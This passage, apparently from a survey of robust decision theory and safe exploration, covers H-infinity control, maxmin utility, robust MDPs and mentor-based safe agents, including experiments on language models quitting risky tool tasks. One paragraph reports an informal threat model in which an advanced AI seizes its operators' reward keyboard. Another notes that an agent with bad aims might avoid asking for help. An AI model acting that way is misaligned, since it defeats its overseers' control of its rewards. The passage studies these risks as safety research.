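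To show that one controller works for the whole set, engineers use the small-gain theorem, which goes back to Zames's *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* (1966). A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Under the theorem, two stable systems that feed into each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains is less than 1 (Griggs, Anderson and colleagues, 2007). If a signal shrinks to 80% of its size on each trip round the loop, the signal and all its echoes add up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the original. If the product is 1 or more, the echoes may grow without limit.

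In robust control, the unknown Δ is one of the two systems and everything else is the other. Since the gain of Δ is at most 1, the controller *C* is safe for the whole set if

‖*W*<sub>e</sub>*T*‖<sub>∞</sub> < 1, where *T* = *PC*/(1 + *PC*).

*T* is the response of the controlled system to commands, and the double bars stand for the H-infinity norm, the highest value across all frequencies. The condition means that the possible relative error times the strength of the response must stay below 1 at every frequency. Doyle and colleagues prove that a controller that doesn't meet this condition will fail to stabilize at least one system in the set.

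Stability alone isn't much use if the controller never corrects anything. The share of a disturbance that remains after the controller has acted is *S* = 1/(1 + *PC*), and *S* + *T* = 1 at every frequency. This forces a trade-off. Where the model may be wrong by 200%, *T* must have a magnitude below 0.5, so more than half of any disturbance will get through. To manage the trade-off, the designer picks a second weight *W*<sub>d</sub> for how much leftover disturbance matters at each frequency. In its simplest form, H-infinity control then looks for the stabilising controller that achieves

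min<sub>*C*</sub> ‖*W*<sub>d</sub>*S*‖<sub>∞</sub>,

which makes the worst weighted disturbance as small as possible. This is the worst-case rule, with a frequency in the place of a possible world, whereas LQG control minimises an average. To guarantee that performance stays within its limit for every system in the set, the controller has to keep |*W*<sub>d</sub>*S*| + |*W*<sub>e</sub>*T*| below 1 at every frequency.

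Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese illustrate the theory in their *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. A motor turns a beam with a weight at its end, and the nominal model treats the beam as rigid. Their first controller performs very well on that model, settling the tip in its new position within a few tenths of a second. But the same controller is unstable on a more detailed model that lets the beam bend, because it acts fast enough to make the beam vibrate. They then keep the rigid model and treat the bending as a bounded error, which reaches about 15 times the nominal response at the beam's natural frequency. The first controller fails the small-gain test, but a slower one passes it.

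On the rigid model, the second controller moves the beam through exactly the same motion as the first, but a thousand times more slowly, so the beam takes a few minutes to settle. Most of this slowdown was not needed for safety, since the first controller would have passed the same test if slowed by a factor of only 50.

### Worst cases in decision theory

Economists took Ellsberg's urns as evidence that people reason about some bets in a similar way. Besides the urn with three colours, Ellsberg described a simpler case with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also holds 100 red and black balls, but the bettor doesn't know how many of each. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. As with the three-colour urn, no single probability supports both choices.

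In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such choices a rigorous foundation, the maxmin expected utility rule already applied to the device. The rule scores each act by its lowest average utility over a set of distributions, called a credal set. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the bettor thinks between 30% and 70% of the balls in the second urn are red. A bet on either colour from that urn then scores 30, while a bet on the first urn scores 50.

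Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, two of which distinguish it from ordinary expected utility. The first is that an agent indifferent between two bets considers a mixture of them, such as tossing a coin to choose between them, at least as good as either. The agent may prefer the mixture, as with the second urn, because a bettor who lets a fair coin choose the colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains. The mixed bet therefore scores 50, while each separate bet scores only 30. The second axiom is that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any option. An agent satisfies these two axioms and some standard conditions, such as consistent rankings, exactly when it follows the maxmin rule for some credal set. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory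 of learning agents, builds on the same idea.

The theorem defends worst-case reasoning against the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't specify which credal set to use. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) complains that the economic literature in general justifies using a set of priors without explaining how to choose the set.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, replaced the sharp edge of the set with a penalty. Their agent has a reference model *p* but fears that it is slightly wrong. It imagines an opponent who may replace *p* with any other distribution *q*, at a price that rises with the distance between them. The agent scores an act *f* by

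min<sub>*q*</sub> [ E<sub>*q*</sub> *u*(*f*) + θ · *D*(*q*, *p*) ],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from *p*, and θ is the price of each unit. A very large θ makes distortion too expensive, so the agent simply maximises expected utility under *p*. As θ approaches 0, the agent moves towards pure worst-case reasoning. The minimum has a convenient closed form, −θ ln E<sub>*p*</sub>[*e*<sup>−*u*/θ</sup>], which gives these scores for the unfamiliar device with its 5% chance of harm:

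| Price of distortion, θ | Use it untested | Test first | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 50 | −6.9 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −70.0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −97.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −99.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The opponent distorts the model most where the agent has the most to lose. At θ = 50, the opponent raises the chance of harm from 5% to 32% if the agent uses the device untested, but only to 6% if the agent tests it first. An agent with a moderate θ is therefore wary of the dangerous act but not pessimistic about everything.

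Hansen and Sargent advise choosing θ so that the agent's data could not reliably distinguish the opponent's model from the reference model, because an agent has little reason to fear a model that the data have already discredited. The divergence in the penalty is infinite if *q* gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under *p*, so the agent guards against wrong probabilities but not against possibilities missing from the reference model.

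### Robust Markov decision processes

When the agent makes a series of choices instead of one, researchers often model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to the possible next states. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate in practice.

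The robust version gives each action *a* in each state *s* a set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of possible probability distributions over the next state. Iyengar proves that the agent can then plan backwards from the last period with a worst-case form of the Bellman equation:

*V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*p*∈𝒫(*s*,*a*)</sub> E<sub>*p*</sub>[ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*<sub>*n*+1</sub>(*s*′) ].

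Here *V*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*) is the best guaranteed reward from period *n* onwards, *s*′ is the next state, and *r* is the immediate reward. For each action, the agent finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest total of immediate and later reward. It then picks the action for which this lowest total is highest.

A simple example is a machine that is either working or broken. In each period, the operator can run a working machine fast for a reward of 10, or gently for a reward of 6. The machine may break at the end of the period, after which it earns nothing and stays broken. The operator estimates the chance of breaking at 10% when the machine runs fast, but it could be as high as 30%. For gentle running, the estimate is 2% and the upper limit is 4%.

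With one period left, the operator runs the machine fast, since its later condition doesn't matter, and earns 10. With two periods left, the guaranteed reward is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 if the operator runs it fast now and 6 + 0.96 × 10 = 15.6 if the operator runs it gently, so fast is still better. With three left, running it fast guarantees 10 + 0.7 × 17 = 21.9 and running it gently guarantees 6 + 0.96 × 17 = 22.3, so gently is better. Over six periods, the robust plan is to run the machine gently for the first four and fast for the last two. An operator who trusted the estimates would run it fast in all six.

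| Plan for six periods | Expected reward if the estimates are right | Expected reward at the upper limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | 46.9 | 29.4 |
| Gently four times, then fast twice | 40.8 | 37.0 |

The robust plan gives up 6.1 if the estimates are right and gains 7.6 if the upper limits are right. In the second case, it also raises the machine's chance of still working after six periods from 12% to 42%.

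The equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which Iyengar explains with an imaginary adversary who chooses the probabilities. Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice for one state and period never restricts its later choices. Shapiro (2014) traces the idea to the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, and defines it as the property that lets an agent split the problem into stages. Without it, the worst probabilities for tomorrow may depend on what the adversary chose today, and the agent can no longer work backwards one period at a time.

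Rectangularity does no harm in the machine example, where the highest chance of breaking is the worst in every period. But it can be badly misleading when one unknown fact has opposite effects in different states. Suppose an agent passes through two states and can earn 10 in each. It succeeds with probability *h* in the first state and 1 − *h* in the second, where *h* is a fixed number between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected total is 10 whatever *h* is. But a rectangular adversary can use *h* = 0.2 in the first state and *h* = 0.8 in the second, so the robust Bellman equation gives the journey a value of only 4. An agent with a safe alternative worth 5 would turn down the journey, even though *h* can't have both values. Iyengar accepts that the assumption is not always appropriate and finds it especially troublesome when the process has no end. He also shows that its effects in endless processes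 are not serious if the agent must use the same decision rule in every period.

In exchange, the agent gets a problem it can solve. Feldbaum's controller has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, but a robust agent's best policy depends only on the current state. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) reports that robustness adds practically no extra computation when the uncertainty sets are bounded by Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, a policy that ignores beliefs can't improve as evidence comes in.

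### Too much pessimism

Worst-case plans can also be useless. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes a learning method from 1994 that judges each action by its worst possible return. It cites a survey of the field for Gaskett's experimental finding in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

This can happen when an agent expects ruin whatever it does, and so has no reason to be careful. In the machine example, an operator who treats every possible breakdown as certain expects the machine to break at the end of the first period, however gently it runs. Running it fast then earns 10 and running it gently earns 6, so the operator runs it fast.

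Defenders of robustness reply that the designer can tune the size of the set. The table gives the robust plan for the same machine as the upper limits rise.

| Highest chance of breaking, fast | Highest chance of breaking, gentle | Gentle periods out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0 |
| 14% | 2.4% | 1 |
| 20% | 3% | 3 |
| 30% | 4% | 4 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A moderately large set makes the operator careful, but an enormous one makes the operator as reckless as having no set at all. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, in which the agent assumes that at each later step it will take the worst action with some fixed probability and the best action otherwise. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns*, which consults a mentor, has a similar adjustment. At a setting of 95%, it considers only its most probable world-models, just enough to cover 95% of its belief.

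Tuning answers the objection that robust plans are useless, but it weakens the original guarantee, which was supposed to cover every model the designer couldn't rule out. Shrinking the set to get a more useful plan leaves some of those models out. A 95% setting also reintroduces probabilities, since the agent needs a prior to decide which models are most probable.

### Where the set comes from

Critics of robustness can therefore object that the result depends on how the designer chooses the set, much as a Bayesian's result depends on the prior. The set may be too small, but it may also be too large. Dahleh and colleagues point out that a controller will be too conservative if the set includes systems that can't exist. The small-gain theorem is mathematically convenient but encourages this problem because, as LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes, it doesn't use any special structure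 in the set.

Engineers reply that they don't draw the set arbitrarily. Physical knowledge often supplies a limit. In one example from Doyle and colleagues, the designer knows that a system's delay is at most 0.1 seconds, which fixes the largest possible error at every frequency. Their formula for *W*<sub>e</sub> deliberately allows for more error than this. At 1 radian per second, it allows for 21%, although the delay can cause an error of only 10%. Measurements can also supply limits. In another of their examples, the designer measures the system's response several times at each frequency and makes *W*<sub>e</sub> large enough to cover all the results. Doyle and colleagues would like the set to cover everything the real system could do, but they accept that this is impossible and that the engineer must always make a "leap of faith".

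For Markov decision processes, Iyengar builds the sets from statistical confidence regions. If the machine broke in 2 of 20 fast runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of breaking is about 1% to 32%, with the top end close to the upper limit in the example. With 10 breakdowns in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 5% and 18%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also uses a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a probability the designer chooses in advance, and looks for the policy that does best in its worst case over that region.

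This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, and it gives the designer a more transparent choice than a full prior does. But it fits badly with the demand for safety from the first action, because somebody had to break the machine to get the data. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* raises this objection to robust Markov decision processes in general. It argues that they require approximate knowledge of the probabilities everywhere, and that getting this knowledge means observing every failure the robust policy is supposed to prevent. The criticism doesn't apply to limits that come from physics, or to failures that a designer can study safely in a laboratory or in records of past accidents. If neither is available and a single failure would be final, the agent needs to learn which actions are safe from another source, such as a mentor who already knows.

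## The case for caution with a mentor

Gathering information looked easy in the device example because the test was harmless. Suppose now that testing means switching the device on for a moment. If the device is harmful, the test causes the harm with probability *q*, in which case the agent loses 100 on top of the 1 it gave up for the test. The expected value of testing is then 8.5 − 5*q*. Using the device untested is still worth 4.5, so testing is worse when *q* is above 0.8.

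If *q* is 0.5, testing is worth 6, so an agent that maximises expected value runs the test. Each test has a 2.5% chance of causing the harm, so an agent that tests twenty such devices has about a 40% chance of causing it at least once. An agent that follows the worst-case rule tests none of them, so it does no harm but also gains and learns nothing.

Now suppose that a mentor can tell harmful devices from benign ones, and that asking reduces the agent's reward by 2. With *q* at 0.5, the choices are:

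| Act | Benign (95%) | Harmful (5%) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it untested | +10 | −100 | 4.5 | −100 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first | +9 | −1 or −101 | 6 | −101 |
| Ask the mentor | +8 | −2 | 7.5 | −2 |

Asking has the highest expected value whenever *q* is above 0.2, and it can't cause the harm. But the worst-case rule also rules out asking, because −2 is worse than 0. The third position, which combines caution with a mentor, therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask.

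### Why exploring everything is fatal

In every environment a computer could simulate, the expected future reward of Inq, the agent that explores by information gain, approaches the best attainable from its current position. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call any agent with this guarantee strongly asymptotically optimal, and prove that, under an assumption about its environment, it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

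The theorem relies on a "No Heaven" assumption that the true environment offers no course of action that leads to almost maximal reward forever. It says that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or reach a point where it is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

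If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient this ability.

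The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent tries a certain plan five times and never again. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries the plan a sixth time, and then gives maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the agent must become optimal there as well. But an agent that never makes the sixth attempt has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment it passes up maximal reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. This argument would fail only if the agent already earned nearly the maximum without a sixth attempt, which the No Heaven assumption rules out.

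The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000.

One of the three researchers remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump because it can't leave such a question unsettled.

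The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't imply that all exploration is a mistake. A Bayesian agent that weighs the risks can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always yields 0.5. The other has an even chance of yielding 0 forever, and otherwise yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

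Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given their theorem. But the agent may stop before it learns something valuable, and whether it stops before trying something fatal depends on its prior. Someone who already knows which actions are fatal could help with both problems.

### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues then designed Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own. At most steps, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to a mentor and watches. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and how the mentor acts, and the probability that it hands over control rises with the information it expects to gain about both, using almost the same formula as Inq.

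They proved that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero, for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does. They also proved that, in the limit, Mentee's expected future reward is at least what the mentor would get from the same position. Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor, which an agent that only imitated the mentor could not do.

They tested a simplified version on the kind of 10 × 10 grid they had used for Inq, but added traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three agents without a mentor: Inq, BayesExp (another information-seeking agent), and a Thompson sampling agent. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred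 to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

The experiment favoured Mentee in some ways. The mentor knew where every trap was, and Mentee's model set included a correct model of how the mentor acted. But the mentor wandered aimlessly, so it was a poor guide to reward, and Mentee needed it only for its knowledge of the traps.

Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but its designers acknowledge that it can still destroy itself when it acts alone, if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen. The performance result doesn't rule this out because, like Inq's, it covers only performance from the agent's current position onward.

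### The pessimistic agent

When Mentee acts alone, it maximises expected reward, so it may ignore a terrible possibility that it thinks unlikely. Cohen and Hutter's agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is also cautious when it acts alone. It considers the most probable world-models, taking just enough of them that their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and prefers the policy with the highest score.

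Suppose the agent has five world-models and must choose between a new action and a familiar one:

| World-model | Belief | Running total | Value of new action | Value of familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.9, the agent considers models A to C. The new action is worth at least 0.7 in all of them, so the agent takes it. With β at 0.97, the agent must also consider D, where the new action is worth only 0.1, so it refuses. An agent that averaged over all five models would value the new action at 0.81 and take it.

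To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It calculates the reward this mentor would get in this world, and defers if that exceeds its own pessimistic score by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its best score is 0. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, and the sampled mentor's reward is 0.8. If β is 0.9, the agent's own score is 0.7 and it defers with probability 5%. If β is 0.97, its score falls to 0.5 and the probability rises to 15%.

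So a more pessimistic agent asks more often. In the device example, the worst-case rule rejected asking. This agent avoids that problem because it judges the mentor by a random draw from its beliefs, not by the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter proved three main results, all on the assumption that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are in the agent's model sets. The agent's expected future reward approaches at least the mentor's, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. The third result concerns safety. For a broad class of events *E*, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

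1 − (1 − β) / [*c*<sub>*E*</sub> · *w*(μ)],

where *w*(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true environment μ, and *c*<sub>*E*</sub> is a positive constant that depends on the event. If *E* has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it to the mentor to make it happen or not.

The proof uses a hypothetical world-model that matches the true environment until *E* happens and gives no reward afterward. Until *E* happens, this model predicts the agent's observations as well as the true environment does, so its probability doesn't fall relative to the true environment's. The constant *c*<sub>*E*</sub> is the model's initial probability divided by that of the true environment. If β is high enough, the model always stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes *E* gets a score of 0. The agent then chooses an action with a positive score, or calls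 the mentor if no action has one.

This works even if the designers never describe the disaster, as long as a computer could check for it within the computing limits that define the agent's model set. That makes the result unusually relevant to disasters nobody has foreseen. But the theorem covers every event that can be checked this way, good or bad, so the agent will also tend to avoid unprecedented successes. And it protects only against the first occurrence, so the agent may repeat a harmful act that its mentor has already committed.

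The bound also gives a strong guarantee only when β is very close to 1. If the agent initially gives the true environment a probability of 1%, and the hypothetical model a tenth of that, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act for a long time, then using the agent's resulting beliefs as the prior. If that raised the probability of the true environment to 50%, a β of 0.9995 would be enough.

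Cohen also argues informally, in an online introduction to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that a lower β might prevent some of the worst outcomes. He imagines an advanced AI system whose operators enter its rewards at a keyboard. The system may think that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, or only on which keys somebody presses. A system that gives the second hypothesis enough weight has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic system that still considers the first hypothesis expects a low reward for doing so, because the operators would be dissatisfied. The paper itself warns against relying much on this reassurance without a more rigorous argument.

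### Keeping the total risk small

Mentee and the pessimistic agent both have to update their beliefs over enormous sets of possible worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without such beliefs. Their agent receives an input at each step, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. The payoff μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability that action *y*<sub>*t*</sub> avoids catastrophe for input *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, given that none has happened so far. The agent's overall score is the product of its payoffs,

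μ<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × μ<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) × … × μ<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>, *y*<sub>*T*</sub>),

which is its chance of getting through all *T* steps. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Learning theorists usually want the average regret per step to vanish as *T* grows, but that isn't enough to prevent catastrophes. Suppose an agent runs a risk of 1/√*T* at every step, which vanishes as *T* grows. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% a step, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Over a million steps, the risk is only 0.1% a step, but survival is even less likely. To keep the total risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the agent must keep its risk per step to about one in a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero.

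Their agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer about one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

|μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*)) − μ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, π<sup>*m*</sup>(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

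The left side is the difference in safety, on input *x*, between the mentor's actions for *x* and *x*′. The right side is a constant *L* times the distance between the inputs. If *L* is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action for *x*′ on *x* adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

Plaut and colleagues proved that even with this assumption, no agent can always succeed. If the share of steps on which an agent asks the mentor falls to zero as *T* grows, its expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that a mentor could have avoided with certainty.

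Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. There are far more sections than the agent has questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. For example, suppose an agent faces a million random inputs across 30,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. If *L* is 1, each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

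Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive result for when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. Their agent runs a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which assigns each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. The agent occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep learning. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every input where the mentor has recommended the action the agent is about to take.

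Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm each mistake can do. Together they make both total regret and the share of steps with questions approach zero. If *n* numbers describe each input, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup>, and the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, the second bound is about 100,000 questions if *n* is 1 and about 720,000 if *n* is 10. An agent with detailed inputs would therefore need help on most steps for a very long time.

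### Mistakes that can't be undone

So far, this agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. An agent that also tries to earn reward faces what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to 0 forever. An agent that can learn only by trying the actions has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess.

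Plaut and colleagues extend their results to Markov decision processes with such irreversible choices, infinitely many states and no resets. They prove that an algorithm exists whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*, so regret per step and the rate of asking approach zero. Their assumptions are like those in their 2024 work, but they now compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, along the mentor's own path. This is stricter than the test Mentee passes, because an agent that ruined itself early would fall further behind the mentor at every step.

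Plaut and colleagues begin their proof by showing that an algorithm that learns from seeing the mentor's action at every step can also learn from seeing it at a random sample of steps. They then add the rule about unfamiliar states, which turns the algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they show that any algorithm that can guarantee avoiding catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

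In the last stage, Plaut and colleagues turn the safety guarantee into one about reward, even though an agent that avoids disaster can still waste its time. The agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the safety guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. They can therefore choose a definition based on the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which lets them derive the guarantee about reward.

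Earlier results of this kind, by Kosoy (2019) and Maillard and colleagues (2019), assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. However, Kosoy's agent can learn to act optimally even if its mentor doesn't, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will match the mentor.

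### Experiments on asking and quitting

All these guarantees assume that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes experiments he and his collaborators ran to test how well existing AI systems do this, and what happens if they can decline a risky task.

One series used CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right wall. It had learned to go right, which during training had the same result as going for the coin.

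The researchers then let the agent ask for help, after which a mentor played the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to ask with a baseline in which the agent asked at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent gave no action a high probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step, which made help more likely the longer a level lasted. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than the baseline.

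This counts against the theory, because a coin in a new place is the kind of change a cautious agent should notice. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. He adds that asking for help at a fixed rate works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were deadly, help would often come too late.

A second study tested whether the probabilities that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, assign to their answers show when they are likely to be wrong. Plaut and his collaborators gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, so answers with a probability of 80%, for example, were not right 80% of the time. More capable chat models were no better calibrated. But the probabilities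 still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more capable models. A model could therefore use a low probability as a signal to ask for help, even if the probability is inaccurate.

The third study replaced the mentor with the option to quit. In 2025, Plaut and his collaborators tested 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks that require software tools. Another language model scored each result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one condition, the instructions didn't mention quitting. In another, they told the model it could quit at any time. In the third, they told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely.

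| Instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit in stated circumstances | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Changing only the instructions produced a gain of 0.40 on a three-point scale with almost no loss of helpfulness, which is encouraging. The commercial models in the test gained even more, 0.64 on average. But the study didn't include a prompt that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the gain. The models also completed only one set of tasks, and another model judged the results.

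### How good the mentor must be

Mentors make mistakes. Suppose the mentor in the device example approves a harmful device with probability *r*. Asking is then worth 7.5 − 5*r* on average, which is better than a test with *q* at 0.5 as long as *r* is below 0.3. But at an error rate of 0.3, an agent that asked about twenty devices would have about a 26% chance of causing harm.

None of the theorems can fix this, because they measure the agent against its mentor. If the mentor is certain to cause a disaster eventually, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that it may be better to avoid a dangerous application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

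Cohen and colleagues argue that Mentee's mentor has to act safely but doesn't have to detect danger in someone else's plan, which makes the role somewhat less demanding. Some methods require a supervisor to spot and veto dangerous actions, and a person may fail to recognise a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous. The same person would probably never carry out that sequence, because it is so complicated and unfamiliar. Their argument seems right when the mentor is in familiar situations, but it is less convincing if the agent hands over control in a predicament that the mentor would never have got into.

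A mentor must also be available and respond quickly enough. If agents defer as often as Mentee did in its experiment, a mentor who works at their speed could serve at most about fifteen of them. Plaut argues that asking only when uncertain makes supervision more practical than constant monitoring, and that an agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback while it waits. He admits that an agent with bad aims might avoid asking. He proposes training agents to be uncertain about their objective, which would give them a reason to ask.

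### Whether the agent would ever act alone

An agent that always deferred to its mentor would be as safe as the mentor but pointless. In a comment on Cohen's introduction to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Rohin Shah objects that if β is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent may end up always deferring. Cohen had conceded that an agent with a safe β might never become much better than a human.

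The theorem on deferring is only a partial answer to this. For any fixed β, the probability of deferring approaches zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no upper bound on how long that takes, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still defer for longer than anyone could wait.

Cohen and Hutter do show that a pessimistic agent need not merely copy its mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For harder tasks, they argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. But in the earlier calculation, a strong safety guarantee required much more pessimism, 99.999%, and they have no result showing how much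 an agent that pessimistic could achieve.

Computation is another obstacle. Cohen calls the pessimistic agent definitely intractable, and he worries that any practical approximation might lose the safety results. The agents of Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian calculations but must measure exactly how far each new situation is from the ones they have asked about, and the CoinRun results suggest that existing detectors can't do this reliably. Their guarantees also weaken quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a situation. With ten numbers, the 2025 bound on regret per step falls to about 0.1 only after about 10<sup>22</sup> steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might learn much faster, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

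### When nobody can help

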